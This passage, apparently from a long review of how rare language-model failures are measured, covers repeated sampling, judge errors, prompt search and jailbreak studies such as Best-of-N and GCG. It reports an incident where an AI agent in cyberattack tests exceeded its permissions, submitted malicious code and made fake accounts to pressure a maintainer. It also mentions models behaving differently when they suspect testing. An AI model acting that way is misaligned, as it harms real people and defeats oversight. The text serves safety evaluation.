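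Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 responses per estimate. In the three categories they highlight, the average weighted-ensemble estimate was off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But in two of the three, the proposal they built for that method produced harmful responses less often than the original model did. A proposal is meant to produce them more often, so this suggests poor tuning. The failures were also fairly common. The first request failed 2.6% of the time, and 1,024 direct samples would have estimated that rate with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, similar to the scatter in the weighted-ensemble estimates. The scatter was clearly smaller only on the rarest request, which failed 0.25% of the time, at about 0.07 points compared with 0.16 for direct sampling.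 Weighted ensemble looks promising for rare failures, but these results are too few to rank it above importance sampling.

### Errors on ordinary questions

Rare failures also occur on harmless tasks. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They gave these to three small models, sampling with the usual randomness, and estimated failure rates as low as 0.0254% for one model and 0.0614% for another on the same problem. Both models would score above 99.9% on an ordinary test, but one fails more than twice as often as the other.

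These errors were largely input-rare rather than sampling-rare, even though the questions are easy and the models nearly always answer them correctly. Most of the errors came from particular numbers, and the models repeated them across many samples of the same question. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, run with little reasoning, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On a recipe problem, 86% of the failures by a Qwen mathematics model occurred when the recipe called for one part water, which led the model to convert cups to teaspoons unnecessarily.

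Kim and colleagues' definition of a failure favoured this result. They took a majority vote over up to 24 responses to each question and counted a failure only if the vote was wrong. If a model errs on 10% of its responses to a question, a vote among 16 responses goes wrong less than once in 16,000 times, but if it errs on 90% of them, the vote is almost always wrong. Voting therefore removes most sampling-rare errors from the count, and they found that failures became more concentrated on particular numbers as the number of votes rose. Their results show that easy questions can hide input-rare failures, but are weaker evidence of how often a single response goes wrong.

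### Errors by the judge

Repeated sampling gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 responses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 responses per request, a model that never failed would appear to have failed on about 63% of requests.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the measured success rate can depend on the judge. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. A method that counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success found at least one success for every request. A trained classifier found at least one for 80% of the requests, a Qwen3 model following written instructions for 50%, and a researcher who read the responses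 for about 42%. Some of the responses that the looser methods accepted were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

The 42% is an informal estimate based on one person's judgement, but it is probably closer to the truth than 100%. It still shows that repetition has a large effect, because none of the three automatic methods found a success on any of the 50 requests when Llama 2 gave only one response to each.

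False alarms matter much more than missed failures when failures are rare. If p is the true failure rate, the share of responses that the judge flags is

(share of failures caught) × p + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − p)

Suppose a prompt's true failure rate is one in 10,000. If the judge misses 20% of failures but never raises a false alarm, the estimate will be 20% too low. If it instead catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, then in 100,000 responses it will flag about ten real failures and a hundred harmless ones, and the estimate will be about 11 times the true rate.

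One remedy is for a person to read every response the judge flags, which is 110 out of 100,000 in this example. Testing the judge in advance is harder. By the 3/n rule, showing that its false-alarm rate is below one in a million would require it to make no mistakes on three million responses known to be harmless.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge makes errors, but their results for Olmo limit how common false alarms could have been. If the judge had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of Olmo's harmless responses at random, about 63% of the requests would have had at least one response flagged as harmful. The actual share was 17.9%, which implies a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 50,000, even if every flag was a mistake. The rate could have been higher for the other models, because partial compliance is harder to classify than a plain refusal, so the figures for those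 models are less certain. Still, false alarms would have to be several times more common than the upper limit for Olmo to explain the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Replaying an incident

Repeated sampling can also show whether an observed failure was a fluke. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that 10 of 122 runs were affected and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software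 project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). Such actions were therefore common in this test, but the rate of the most serious conduct is harder to estimate. It occurred in one of the 43 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.06% and 12% at 95% confidence. The original runs are also a poor basis for an estimate because investigators singled out that conduct after seeing it, a problem that fresh runs avoid.

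In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 frequently attacked again, even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The original attack is therefore very unlikely to have been a one-in-a-million sample. The model was prone to attack in situations like this, although they may be rare in ordinary use.

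The replays don't give the exact probability of the original attack, because they could not repeat the original input, which included everything that websites, programs and people sent back during the run. The replays simulated these responses. In both the incident and the replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications. This conclusion was true only in the replays. The model's answers to direct questions weaken the argument that it would have held back if it had known that its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

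## What searching over prompts finds and what resampling finds

A replay starts from a situation where a model has already failed. A tester who has not yet found a failure must decide how to divide the budget between new prompts and repeated responses to the same prompts. Suppose the tester has a budget of 10,000 responses and draws prompts at random from the traffic of models A, B and C. Model A always fails on one prompt in 10,000, model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it responds to any prompt, and model C fails 1% of the time on 1% of prompts. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure.

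| Design | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, one response each | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 100 prompts, 100 responses each | 1% | 63% | 47% |
| One prompt, 10,000 responses | 0.01% | 63% | 1% |

For model C, each prompt has a 1% chance of being weak, and 100 responses to a weak prompt include at least one failure 63% of the time. Each prompt therefore has about a 0.63% chance of revealing a failure. Over 100 prompts, this gives the 47% chance of finding at least one failure.

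Every design produces an average of one failure on each model, but sampling the same prompt repeatedly makes failures cluster. With 100 prompts, a tester of model A has a 99% chance of seeing no failures and a 1% chance of seeing a hundred or more, nearly all of them redundant.

This pattern holds for any model. If the tester takes m responses to one random prompt, the chance that all of them pass is E[(1 − p(X))ᵐ]. If each response goes to a fresh prompt, the chance is (1 − r)ᵐ, where r is the overall failure rate. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function, one whose graph bends upwards, is at least the function of the average. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to the power m is convex, so

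E[(1 − p(X))ᵐ] ≥ (1 − r)ᵐ

Repeats are therefore at least as likely as fresh prompts from the same distribution to miss every failure. For two responses, the probabilities of missing every failure differ by exactly Var(p(X)), the between-prompt variance. They are equal only if every prompt has the same p(x), as in model B.

### When repeats are worth the cost

The inequality assumes that the tester can always get another prompt from the same distribution without extra work. Prompts are often scarce. Angell and colleagues had 313 harmful requests, so a tester with their list and a budget of 10,000 responses would have 9,687 left after sending each request once. The tester could use these on rewordings, which can change p(x) by several orders of magnitude, or on repeats of the original requests.

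Sometimes only one prompt matters, as when a company sends an agent the same instruction every night and needs to know how often the agent fails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also keeps the prompt fixed. Deployment risk may average over many prompts, but fixing one separates the problem of finding rare responses from that of finding prompts.

Testers also need repeated samples to estimate p(x). A developer who samples one response to each of 10,000 prompts and finds one failure does not know whether to block that prompt or retrain the model. A hundred more responses to the prompt would nearly always distinguish model A from model B.

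New prompts can also be expensive. Suppose writing one costs as much as sampling 100 responses, and the tester's total budget would cover 10,000 responses. The tester could use it for 99 prompts with one response each, or 50 prompts with 100 responses each. For model C, the chance of finding a failure is about 1% with the 99 prompts and 27% with the 50. For model A, using more prompts is still slightly better, with a 1% chance compared with 0.5%.

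### Estimating the share of prompts that fail

Random prompts rarely reveal a failure that occurs on one prompt in a billion, so red teams, which can be people or programs, search for prompts that seem likely to cause one. But a red team that finds nothing cannot tell whether failures are absent or very rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating the red team as a random process that produces prompts. The tester can then ask how likely that process is to produce a prompt that causes a failure, even if it has never produced one.

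Wu and Hilton, who worked at the center, were the first to formally study this problem for language models, in October 2024. Researchers had already studied it for image classifiers. Wu and Hilton estimated the chance that a random prompt would make a greedily decoded model choose a particular target token next. They drew prompts from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. Each token was drawn independently of the others, so they could calculate the exact probability of every prompt.

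The models had one, two or four layers. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each recipe. They limited each estimation method to roughly 65,000 runs, so few that random prompts would probably not produce even the most common targets.

Two of their methods apply importance sampling to prompts instead of responses. The proposal distribution comes from a search that favours the target. One method calculates which tokens tend to raise the target's score and makes each of them more likely, independently of the rest. The other takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

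Another method, a form of activation extrapolation, can estimate the target's probability without finding a prompt that produces it. The tester runs the model on random prompts and records its internal activity just before it chooses a token. The method splits each record into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target and one containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, and the estimate is the fraction of pairs that would make the model choose the target. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, one has an unusually high first part and another has an unusually favourable second part, and only their combination would produce the target. No prompt in the sample succeeds, but one of the million pairs does, so the estimate is one in a million.

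The pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent. When Wu and Hilton ran the method with many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, which indicates that the independence assumption was wrong.

The loss used to score estimates depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the random walk, 1.92 for the independent-token search, 2.16 for activation extrapolation and 2.62 for the best constant guess. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high, and a loss of 2.62 to one about 5 times too low or 36 times too high. The random walk was therefore useful but far from precise, even on tiny models with artificial prompts.

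The scores also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, which would have made the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester in a real deployment would not have those probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

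Their own estimation method divides a rare event into several more common steps. It starts with many samples of internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. If one in ten samples survives each of six rounds, the estimated probability is one in a million. This method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. If underestimates were penalized much more, the older activation method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

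### Estimates that do not need a failing prompt

Importance sampling did better in these tests, but it depends on finding failing prompts, which can be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled number. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a more worrying example, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A red team that does not think of that condition could test the model for years without seeing a failure.

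The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how much knowledge of a model's internals could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. A tester who knows this can estimate the three probabilities with about three million samples in total, then multiply them to get one in 10¹⁸. Seeing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

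Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual prompts cause all three, the true probability is one in a million, and the multiplied estimate is a trillion times too low. Real failures may well have common causes, especially if a model deliberately looks for an opportunity to misbehave. The center's researchers acknowledge this difficulty and hope to detect such connections by following how training builds them into the model.

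The Alignment Research Center has made progress on a simpler problem. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights, without running the network. Using the same amount of computation as N random samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. But the networks had random weights, and the center has not yet extended the method to trained ones.

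Even a perfect method of this kind would need a description of the prompts. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that only measurement can show how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, and that the center has spent very little time on real prompt distributions. Wu and Hilton's artificial recipes avoided this problem, so their results are little evidence of how well the methods would work on real chatbot traffic.

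### Dividing computation between search and sampling

Testers can also combine the two approaches by searching for a better prompt and then sampling it repeatedly. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) examines how to divide a fixed amount of computation between improving the prompt and sampling responses. Most earlier attacks used nearly all their computation to improve the prompt and then generated a single greedy response.

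The researchers ran five published search algorithms on 100 harmful requests against four open-weight models, two of which had extra defences. They saved the prompt from every step of each search, sampled many responses to it at temperature 0.7, and had a judge score how harmful each response was. They could then calculate what any split of effort between searching and resampling would have achieved.

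One step of prompt improvement took as much computation as sampling between 35 and 392 responses, depending on the algorithm. With the same total computation, searching less and sampling more therefore raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points. Sampling more also matched the harm from the usual single-response attack with up to 100 times less computation, and using 100 to 200 samples required the least. Results were similar whether the samples all came from the final prompt or from prompts along the way.

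This is partly because most of the algorithms barely improved their prompts. Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each step's prompt and compared their success rate with that of 50 responses to the first prompt. Only GCG, which uses the model's gradients to adjust text added to the request, improved consistently. PAIR, which has another language model rewrite the request, made smaller gains. AutoDAN had little room to improve on the two models without extra defences, because it began with handwritten templates that already worked well on them. An algorithm that tries one response per step can therefore appear to be finding better prompts when it is mainly taking more samples.

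GCG worked mostly by suppressing refusals. Responses fell into three rough groups by harm score: refusals, responses that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful responses. As the search continued, refusals became less common, but the share of non-refusals that were harmful hardly changed on three of the four models. A version of GCG that rewarded harmful content directly showed much the same pattern, which Beyer and colleagues could not explain.

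This can be written as a product:

p(x) = (chance of not refusing) × (chance of harm if the model doesn't refuse)

Suppose a model refuses 98% of the time and 30% of its other responses are harmful, so p(x) is 0.6%. A prompt search that cuts refusals to 80% raises p(x) to 6%. If the search never changes the harmful share of non-refusals, p(x) cannot exceed 30%. Repeated sampling would still help at that limit, because ten responses would include at least one harmful response 97% of the time.

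The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. The table gives GCG's success rates.

| Model | One response | 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra refusal training | 6% | 37% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one response and less safe with 50. Each gap is only seven or eight requests out of 100, so chance could explain either, and the other four algorithms did not show a clear reversal. But Angell and colleagues found a similar reversal between two models without any prompt search, which makes this one more believable. The defended models show more clearly that a low success rate can be misleading, since further attempts raised one from 6% to 37%.

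Resampling does not replace searching over prompts, though. On Llama 3.1, 50 responses to the unmodified requests succeeded on 46% of them, and 1,000 responses succeeded on 65%. Fifty responses to prompts from a version of GCG designed for repeated sampling succeeded on 84%. In an appendix, the figure for 1,000 responses to the unmodified requests is 61% or 71%, depending on the temperature, both still well below 84%.

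The comparison favours search partly because it counts only the final responses. Each optimised prompt took 250 steps to find, which used about as much computation as generating 23,000 responses. After five steps, the same version of GCG succeeded on 64% of requests with 50 responses, and the search and sampling together used about as much computation as 510 responses. That success rate is nearly as high as the rate for 1,000 responses without search, for half the computation. When computation is limited, a short search followed by repeated sampling therefore worked better than either one alone. An attacker with a copy of the weights might still prefer the long search, because it can run privately and requires only 50 queries to the deployed model.

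The judge's errors make the exact success rates doubtful. Two people reviewed 400 responses that the judge had flagged. They agreed with it on 59% of the flagged greedy responses, and on 54% of those where only one of many samples had been flagged. When Beyer and colleagues corrected for this, GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 with 50 samples fell only from 65% to 62%, because most successful attacks had several flagged responses. That correction is probably too small, since a judge that wrongly flags one response to a request may wrongly flag similar ones. Single-response rates fell by only about a fifth after correction, which is too little if only 59% of flags were correct. The benefit of sampling is large enough that a bigger correction would not eliminate it.

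### Whether a rare failure always has a prompt that triggers it

A search can succeed only if some prompt makes the failure likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions such a prompt always exists. They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

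Here P₋ is the bad writer, P₊ is the good one, and α is the bad writer's share before the model reads any prompt. As the model reads, it in effect updates the bad writer's share. A sentence that the bad writer is more likely than the good one to produce raises that share.

The theorem assumes that the two writers remain distinguishable. On average, each sentence from the bad writer must multiply the odds by at least e^β, for some fixed β above zero. If α is one in a million and β is 2, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and seven sentences bring them to slightly better than even. The full result covers any behaviour scored from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. If the bad writer's average score is never above some negative number γ, a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

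(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making the bad writer a thousand times less likely adds 6.9/β sentences, or about three and a half when β is 2. Sampling n responses and showing only the best behaved one similarly adds log(n)/β sentences.

The theorem needs more than a nonzero chance of failure, although the abstract gives only that condition, "within the limits of this framework". Model B fails once in 10,000 tries whatever the prompt, so no prompt can make its failure likely. It has no persistently bad writer. Its chance of producing a run of bad responses falls by a factor of 10,000 with each further response, whereas a bad writer with any fixed share of the mixture would make long enough runs far more common.

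In real models, unlike model B, the preceding text strongly affects what the model writes next. It is less clear whether real models contain anything close to a separate bad writer for a given failure. Wolf and colleagues could not extract one, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used that as a substitute. Prompts sampled from the copy made the original model behave badly after roughly three sentences, about the length their fitted values predicted. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

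This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a real model. But the evidence covers one family of models and two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are milder than the crimes in most safety benchmarks. The mechanism also may not explain errors such as a wrong painkiller dose caused by an unlucky digit, which may not involve a bad writer.

The assumption about β can also fail. The theorem treats the prompt and the response as one continuous text, but a chat model could learn that users often paste offensive text without wanting more of it. The pasted text would then be weak evidence about how the model should write. Each sentence would shift the odds only slightly, and the required prompt could be longer than the model can read. The theorem also does not cover filters outside the model, which could block the prompt or the response.

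Wolf and colleagues found hints that alignment training works in the opposite direction. Their estimate of β was about five times larger for the trained chat model than for the model before alignment training. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish. If training reduced α from one in a thousand to one in a billion and raised β from 1 to 5, the prompt needed to reach even odds would shrink from about seven sentences to about four. Their measurements are not enough to establish the conjecture, because they cover only one model family and use a substitute for the bad writer.

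Where the assumptions hold, a sampling-rare failure on ordinary prompts is also an input-rare failure on some unusual ones. A developer then couldn't rely on a one-in-a-billion failure probability on ordinary prompts to protect against someone who chooses the prompt. The theorem doesn't show how often anyone will send those unusual prompts.

### Prompts nobody sends and prompts nobody tries

A search over prompts can produce false positives, which are failing prompts that nobody would send, and false negatives, which are failing prompts that people do send but the search misses. The Alignment Research Center illustrates false positives with a search that adds random noise to training prompts. With enough noise, the search will eventually reach every possible prompt, but the failures it finds may look nothing like the ones that occur in practice.

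A prompt adds q(x)p(x) to the overall failure rate, so a prompt that always fails adds very little if users almost never send it. Suppose a search finds 1,000 strings of odd tokens that make the first painkiller model give a wrong dose every time, and ordinary users send each string once in a trillion queries. Together the strings add one in a billion to the failure rate. Queries that give weights in stones add one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as much. A developer who fixed the model's responses to all the strings could report 1,000 repaired failures, but parents would get almost as many wrong doses as before.

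The same strings could matter a great deal if attackers learned them, so a finding that is a false positive when forecasting accidents can still be a real vulnerability in a security test. Attackers also have reason to make their prompts look natural, because filters can detect improbable text.

False negatives are harder to notice. If a red team invents 10,000 questions about painkillers and none gives a weight in stones, it will report no failures, but 10,000 random queries from real traffic would have a 63% chance of including one that does. The Alignment Research Center lists other reasons a search can miss failures: users may explore subjects that the red team did not consider, attackers may have more resources than the red team, and a capable model may behave well when it suspects a test. Wu and Hilton note that protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to others,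 so fixing the prompts that one search found may not help much.

In principle, importance sampling corrects for false positives, because it gives little weight to prompts the traffic would rarely produce. It cannot correct for kinds of prompts the search never reaches, which is why so many of Wu and Hilton's raw estimates were zero. Calculating the weights also requires the probability of each prompt, which nobody can calculate exactly for real users.

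Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing an estimator based on which error does more harm, since underestimates can miss real failures and overestimates can waste an auditor's effort. For most safety decisions, missing real failures is more dangerous. A developer who finds a strange failing prompt can search past traffic for similar ones and learn within a day whether people send them, but can't do this for a prompt that the search never tried.

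## Best-of-N jailbreaking and the effect of altering the prompt

Best-of-N jailbreaking is an unguided search that varies both the prompt and the sample. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly altered the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, drew one response, and repeated this with new alterations until a judge reported success. A success could be an input-rare failure or a sampling-rare one, and their control experiments help separate the two.

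The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and made up to 10,000 attempts on each at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers reviewed every response it flagged. They counted a response as harmful if it gave relevant information, even incomplete information. Attempts on a request stopped at the first flagged response. If the reviewers overturned that verdict, the attack on that request counted as a failure, although further attempts might have succeeded. Some of the reported success rates are therefore probably a little low.

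The attack got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to respond harmfully to 78% of the requests, GPT-4o to 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50%. When sampled once on each unaltered request, Sonnet responded harmfully to one of the 159 (0.6%) and Gemini to none. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama model with the circuit-breaker defence. In the conference version of the paper, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) add that it worked on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the controls are still informative.

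### Altering the request or repeating it

The success rate rose from 0.6% with one attempt to 78% with 10,000, so repetition alone could explain some of the rise. Hughes and colleagues therefore also drew 500 responses to each unaltered request. On the three text models they highlight, 500 altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 repeats did. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the altered versions succeeded on 24% of requests, which implies about 7% for the repeats. The paper's text seems to swap the figures for the other two models, but its cost table gives 57% for Sonnet and 66% for GPT-4o after 500 altered attempts. With Sonnet, 50 altered attempts succeeded on 34% of requests, a higher rate than 500 repeats achieved.

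The gap has two possible explanations. Altering the request could raise the average p(x), perhaps because safety training contains few badly misspelled requests. Or it could leave the average about the same but make p(x) vary between versions, which also helps the attacker, by Jensen's inequality.

In the experiments with spoken requests, changing one property of a recording, such as its speed or background noise, raised the success rate by at most about 5 percentage points. The researchers also looked for combinations of changes that worked on many requests at once, but these worked only slightly better than the unaltered recording on new requests. None of 480 random combinations succeeded on more than 4% of requests. Even so, repeated attempts with random combinations eventually succeeded on 59% to 87% of requests, depending on the model. Alterations therefore seem to help by adding variation,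 which makes different requests vulnerable at different times, rather than by making the model much less safe on average. The evidence is weaker for text, where the researchers did not run the same tests.

The advantage of altering the prompt also depends on how often the plain request works. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1. Repeating the plain request succeeded on 52 of them, paraphrasing it each time on 69, and altering its characters on 89. The gain from altering characters was less than twofold, compared with 22-fold in the earlier experiment, but repetition alone had already succeeded on about half of the requests, which left less room for improvement.

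### Running the attack at temperature zero

Hughes and colleagues also ran the full attack at temperature zero, keeping the random alterations. On text, the success rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, more than half of its original 50%. The researchers call the differences surprisingly small, which is fair for most of the models but not for Gemini.

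When the researchers removed both prompt alterations and random sampling, by drawing 500 responses to the unaltered request at temperature zero, the success rate hardly rose with further attempts on any text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Altering the prompt can therefore keep the success rate rising without random sampling, and random sampling alone can also do so, but much less effectively.

### How often a successful prompt works again

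The researchers then sent each successful altered prompt another 100 times. The table gives the average share of responses that were harmful.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |

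The table's columns average about 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature zero. The paper's summaries give 20%, 30% and 32% for temperature 1, and 47% for temperature zero, which is well above the table's average. At temperature zero, most prompts worked either nearly always or nearly never, so few individual prompts had a rate near 33%.

These averages overstate how vulnerable a typical altered prompt is. An attack is more likely to stop on a prompt with a high p(x), so the successful prompts are a biased sample. The retest measures c, the chance that a prompt that has just succeeded will succeed again. If the average success rate over all altered versions of a request is 1% and c is 29%, differences between prompts account for about 28% of the variance, and sampling accounts for the rest.

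An invented example shows how the controls work together. Suppose 1% of the altered versions of a request have a p(x) of 30%, and the other versions and the plain request have a p(x) of 0.01%. A successful prompt would work again about 29% of the time. An attacker would have a 79% chance of success with 500 altered versions, but only a 5% chance with 500 repeats of the plain request. Nearly every success would come from a version with a p(x) of 30%, and even those versions would fail 70% of the time.

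The attack in this example could still succeed at temperature zero. If the most likely response were harmful for a tenth of the weak versions, one in 1,000 altered versions would always work. An attacker with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly find one, but an attacker with 500 attempts would have only a 39% chance. Comparing temperatures after 10,000 attempts can therefore understate how much sampling matters for an attacker who makes fewer attempts.

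Spoken requests were less reliable. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, successful recordings worked again 15% of the time on average, but the median was only about 2%, so a few reliable recordings raised the average. Speeding up the original recording by 10% before applying the same alterations also cut the repeat rate roughly tenfold. Even reapplying identical settings lowered the rate from 14.6% to 9.7%, although the new file sounded the same and its numerical values differed only slightly.

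### Randomness and hidden patterns

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness in the system rather than finding reliable patterns. Besides the low repeat rates, they found no clear link between the subject of a request and the alterations that worked on it. Models shown successful and unsuccessful prompts could not tell them apart. For audio, they also trained simple classifiers to predict success from the alterations and a numerical summary of the original recording. The best scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

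This is good evidence that people can't easily see which alterations will work. It is weaker evidence that no pattern exists, because each prompt in the classifier test had only one label, success or failure. A vulnerable prompt that works 15% of the time will usually be labeled a failure, which wrongly suggests that it is safe, and even a perfect estimate of p(x) would predict such labels poorly.

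*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) avoided this problem by drawing 300 responses to each of 100 altered versions of every request, on small open-weight models. A linear formula then predicted p(x) from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. On held-out data, the formula explained 69% of the variation in the logarithm of p(x) among altered versions of the same request. Whether an altered prompt is dangerous is therefore partly determined before sampling begins, even if nothing in its text shows it. Most of these experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens instead of changing the spelling, so the 69% may not apply to misspelled text.

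Biroli also fitted a formula that separates the two sources of variation:

p = exp(−α − η/T)

Here α is a barrier fixed for each request, η is an extra barrier drawn at random for each altered version, and T is the temperature. Since η is never negative, p(x) cannot exceed exp(−α) for any altered version. The table applies the fitted values to a typical request for two of the models at temperature 1.

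| Typical request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average p(x) over altered versions | 5% | 8% |
| p(x) of the median altered version | 5% | 0.4% |
| Highest possible p(x) | 7% | 63% |
| Chance that a successful version works again | 5% | 33% |

The average success rates are similar partly because Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise for each model to make them comparable. But on Gemma, nearly every altered prompt has a similarly low chance of success, so success depends mostly on which response is sampled. On Llama, a small share of the altered prompts accounts for most of the successes. Hughes and colleagues' explanation would therefore fit Gemma much better than Llama.

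The percentages are doubtful. When people checked the responses from one of the other models, they agreed with the judge on only 14% of those it had marked harmful. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, but only on two Qwen models, so the contrast between Gemma and Llama is tentative.

The same requests also tend to be hard across models and repeated runs. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took. The rankings for different models usually had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. Two more runs on GPT-4o mini with new random seeds gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86. An attacker could not predict which misspelling would work, but could predict fairly well which requests would need the most attempts. The claim about randomness is therefore right about individual successful prompts but too strong for the attack as a whole.

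### When repeated attempts count as separate

The calculations above assume that each attempt is a new trial. Zhang and colleagues found that this was false for some of their own attempts. They had sent one fixed prompt 100 times to a model at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so the responses differed only through small numerical effects of batching. Each response looked normal, but the 100 responses were in effect a single attempt. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

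They conclude that repeated attempts count as separate only if the prompt, the model's response or the defence varies at random. To check this, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. The result was 0.97 to 1.00 in their corrected experiments. A low value suggests a problem but does not prove one, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

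A defence can make different decisions about the same prompt if it uses a sampled response to judge whether a request is safe. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that asks the model to assess a request and answer it in a single response, so each attempt samples a new safety decision. For each request, they used a fixed prompt in a form that usually worked on undefended models. With 100 attempts per request on Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 59 of 100 requests at temperature 1 and 16 at temperature zero. Without the defence, the number fell only from 96 to 83. When a separate model made the safety decision, always at temperature zero, the number fell from 21 to 13. Lowering the temperature can also change how readily a model complies, but the undefended results suggest that this explains only a small part of the drop from 59 to 16.

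The results for Gemma 2 9B show why a per-attempt success rate can mislead. The self-assessment defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%, yet the attacker eventually succeeded on 12 requests against the self-assessment and 10 against the classifier. In 10,000 total attempts, about 20 harmful responses got past the self-assessment, fewer than two for each request on which the attacker succeeded. About 440 got past the classifier, or 44 for each such request. The self-assessment's failures were sampling-rare, while the classifier's came from a few prompts that worked nearly half the time.

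### Repeated attempts on current models

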